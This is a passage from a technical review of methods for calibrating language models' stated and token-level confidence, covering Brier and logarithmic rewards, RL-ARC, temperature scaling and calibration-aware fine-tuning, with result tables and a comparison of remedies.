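| Maths | Three maths datasets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On unfamiliar datasets, the Brier reward roughly halved ECE, but confidence and accuracy still differed by more than 20 points on average, which is a large gap. The prompt also told the model to reason about its uncertainty, but this instruction contributed less than the reward. Adding it to the ordinary model's prompt lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it from the prompt of the model trained with the Brier reward raised ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09.

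In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model writes an answer and then rates its confidence in it. Training uses the logarithmic score to reward only the rating, so the model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The model therefore became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as well as less confident overall.

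The improvement carried over to medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but not to CommonsenseQA. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested PPO-M and PPO-C, which rely on a reward model instead of an answer key, and got ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36 on TriviaQA, about the same as with no training.

### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

In theory, the Brier reward does not reduce accuracy, because the best policy under it still picks the most likely answer. Accuracy fell in later experiments, however. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered 65.8% of science questions correctly after training with the Brier reward, compared with 74.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on maths and found accuracy losses of 0.6 to 7.4 points.

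| Model | Accuracy: ordinary reward | Brier reward | RL-ARC | ECE: ordinary reward | Brier reward | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The formula may explain the losses. If a model improves its chance on a hard question from 10% to 20%, its average ordinary reward rises by 0.10, but its best possible average Brier reward rises by only 0.03, from 0.01 to 0.04. The incentive to improve is therefore weakest on the questions the model usually gets wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

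RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's own method, asks the model to rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer. When the answer is right, it penalises a gap between the two ratings, and when the answer is wrong, it penalises a high rating for the reasoning. This recovered most of the lost accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and over half in the Llama model. However, the extra penalties mean the reward is no longer quite proper, because the rating that gets the highest reward is now somewhat below the true probability. Part of the lower ECE may therefore come from a general push towards caution, which helps an overconfident model but could make a calibrated one underconfident.

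The reward can also have no effect. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a Brier term. In the longest, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. From the same starting point, SFT on confidence estimates drawn from the model's internal states reduced ECE to 0.031. The reinforcement learning runs were only lightly tuned, so better settings might have worked. But reinforcement learning can only reward confidence ratings that the model produces, and a model that nearly always outputs 90% provides few alternatives to compare.

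Starting with SFT may avoid this problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first trains the model to state suitable confidence on both right and wrong answers, but to imitate the reasoning behind only the right ones. It then applies reinforcement learning to that model.

### One temperature for every answer

Temperature scaling is the cheapest way to adjust a finished model. It divides the model's raw score for each option, $z_i$, by the same number $T$ before converting the scores into probabilities:

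$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the best calibration on a set of questions with known answers. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

A single temperature can't fix errors that have the same confidence as correct answers. Suppose a model answers 200 two-option questions, each with 99% confidence. It gets 99 of 100 familiar questions right, but only 60 of 100 obscure ones. A temperature of about 3.4 lowers every confidence to 79.5%, which equals the overall accuracy, so ECE is zero. But the model is now underconfident by almost 20 points on the familiar questions and overconfident by the same amount on the obscure ones. Answers with the same raw scores get the same confidence at any temperature. With two options, changing $T$ doesn't change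 how answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

How much rescaling can help depends on how confidence is measured. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of Damani and colleagues' ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so rescaling could only make the model equally doubtful about both. The average token probability of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36, so rescaling it could produce a useful measure of confidence.

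Temperature scaling is hard to improve on when the ranking is reasonable. It gave Li and colleagues' untrained Gemma judge an ECE of 0.083, slightly below the 0.088 of their best trained version, though the trained judge agreed with the majority more often (87% against 81%). But temperature scaling changes only the probabilities, so a chat model that writes "It opened in 1867" will usually still write it, unless the surrounding system uses the rescaled probability to decide when to add a hedge or withhold the answer.

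### Which models can be recalibrated?

Developers who want to retrain a finished chat model often have no access to its earlier stages, so Xiao and colleagues designed their method to work without them. They attribute the model's overconfidence to preference collapse, in which tuning exaggerates the majority's preference. They argue that this exaggeration carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments didn't vary the amount of collapse to see whether calibration changed with it.

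Xiao and colleagues define an accuracy threshold below which a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. The threshold is the highest accuracy that any perfectly calibrated version of the model can reach. If it is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy is "calibratable", while a model with 70% accuracy is "non-calibratable" because perfect calibration would lower its accuracy. They place most preference-tuned models below the threshold, and say that heavy fine-tuning for accuracy can take them above it.

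Finding the threshold for a real model remains an open problem. The threshold also can't be a strict limit if calibration means a low ECE for the chosen answer. A model that is right 83% of the time could report 83% confidence in every answer, and that ECE would be zero without any answers changing. The distinction therefore makes more sense as a description of what fine-tuning tends to achieve.

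### Fine-tuning on the correct letter

For models below the threshold, their method is calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which is ordinary SFT on the letter of the correct answer, using 3,000 questions from three multiple-choice datasets. As in the earlier example of 70% "yes" answers, the SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right.

A second version, RCFT, also trains on the text of the questions, which raises accuracy. It adds a term for calibration as well. On each pass, it groups the questions by confidence, measures each group's accuracy, and pulls the model's top probability towards that accuracy. The table shows results on new questions from the same three datasets.

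| Model | Accuracy: before | CFT | RCFT | ECE: before | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Olmo2-7B | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

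CFT improved calibration in all four models and slightly raised accuracy. The gains also held on ARC-Challenge, school science questions from outside the training data, where ECE fell from 0.09–0.13 to 0.02–0.07 and accuracy rose by 2 to 9 points. CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less certain, because temperature scaling did better in all four models on the original datasets when ECE was calculated from the probability of every option instead of only the top one.

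RCFT's large accuracy gains didn't carry over to ARC-Challenge, where it was at best 0.1 points more accurate than CFT, so the models seem to have learned something specific to the three training datasets. In three models, adding the calibration term at the chosen strength changed ECE by less than 0.002 and lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. In Vicuna, it cut ECE from 0.122 to 0.047, but accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Models trained on the calibration term alone did no better than guessing, with about 25% accuracy and an ECE close to zero.

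CFT largely preserved chat quality. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the tuned models' win rates against GPT-4o stayed within 1.3 points of the original models'. But the calibration tests covered only multiple-choice answers, so they don't show whether CFT would make a model express uncertainty in conversation, such as when it is unsure of a date.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT calibrates well. SFT reduced ECE to about 0.07 on CommonsenseQA and 0.04 on a content moderation task, and the benefit extended to data unlike the training set. GRPO with an ordinary reward was about 3% more accurate on average, but most of its predictions stayed close to 100% confidence.

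### Comparing the remedies

The remedies are hard to rank because researchers tested them on different models and measured different things. "Answer key" in the table means a set of questions with known correct answers.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it improved | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing labels that a reward model contradicts | A reward model | Win rate, clearly on one of two datasets | Misses errors that the reward model shares |
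| F-DPO | A true-or-false check of each answer | Accuracy: fewer false answers | No test of calibration; pushes margins up |
| Training on vote splits | Many votes from varied raters | Judges' calibration and agreement with the majority | No test on chat models; keeps shared biases |
| Robust losses | An assumption about how labels go wrong | Win rate and ranking of answers | Some can strengthen a shared bias |
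| Bounded-margin DPO | A ceiling on the margin | Fewer confident errors than long DPO training | Removes few errors that were already there |
| Removing the hedging direction from a reward model | Hedged and plain copies of answers | The reward model's accuracy on hedged answers | No test on a language model trained with it |
| PPO-M and PPO-C | A reward model; PPO-M also needs preference pairs | Calibration of stated confidence | Little benefit in a later comparison |
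| Brier reward | An answer key and reinforcement learning | Calibration of stated confidence | Up to 9 points of accuracy in some tests |
| Logarithmic reward for confidence only | An answer key and reinforcement learning | Calibration and ranking of answers | Seven days of training on one GPU |
| Self-distilled SFT | An answer key and the model's own correct answers | Calibration and average accuracy | Tests covered only the training tasks |
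| CFT | An answer key for multiple-choice questions | Calibration, with slightly higher accuracy | Calibration tests covered only multiple choice |
| Temperature scaling | An answer key and access to probabilities | Calibration | Can't separate equally confident right and wrong answers |

Prompts and other measures that leave the model unchanged have been less effective. Huang and colleagues found that such measures removed at most 8.3% of confident errors when they also had to preserve most of the correct answers.

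A model can have a lower ECE and still give the same wrong answers. If it gives 1867 as the year the Suez Canal opened, with 95% confidence, recalibration may lower that confidence to 40% but leave 1867 as its top answer. Correcting the labels may teach the model that the canal opened in 1869, yet leave it with 95% confidence in its guesses about dates it has never learned.

Developers who want to correct a model's factual errors and also recalibrate it should probably recalibrate last, because any later tuning can change the accuracy that the model's confidence was fitted to.
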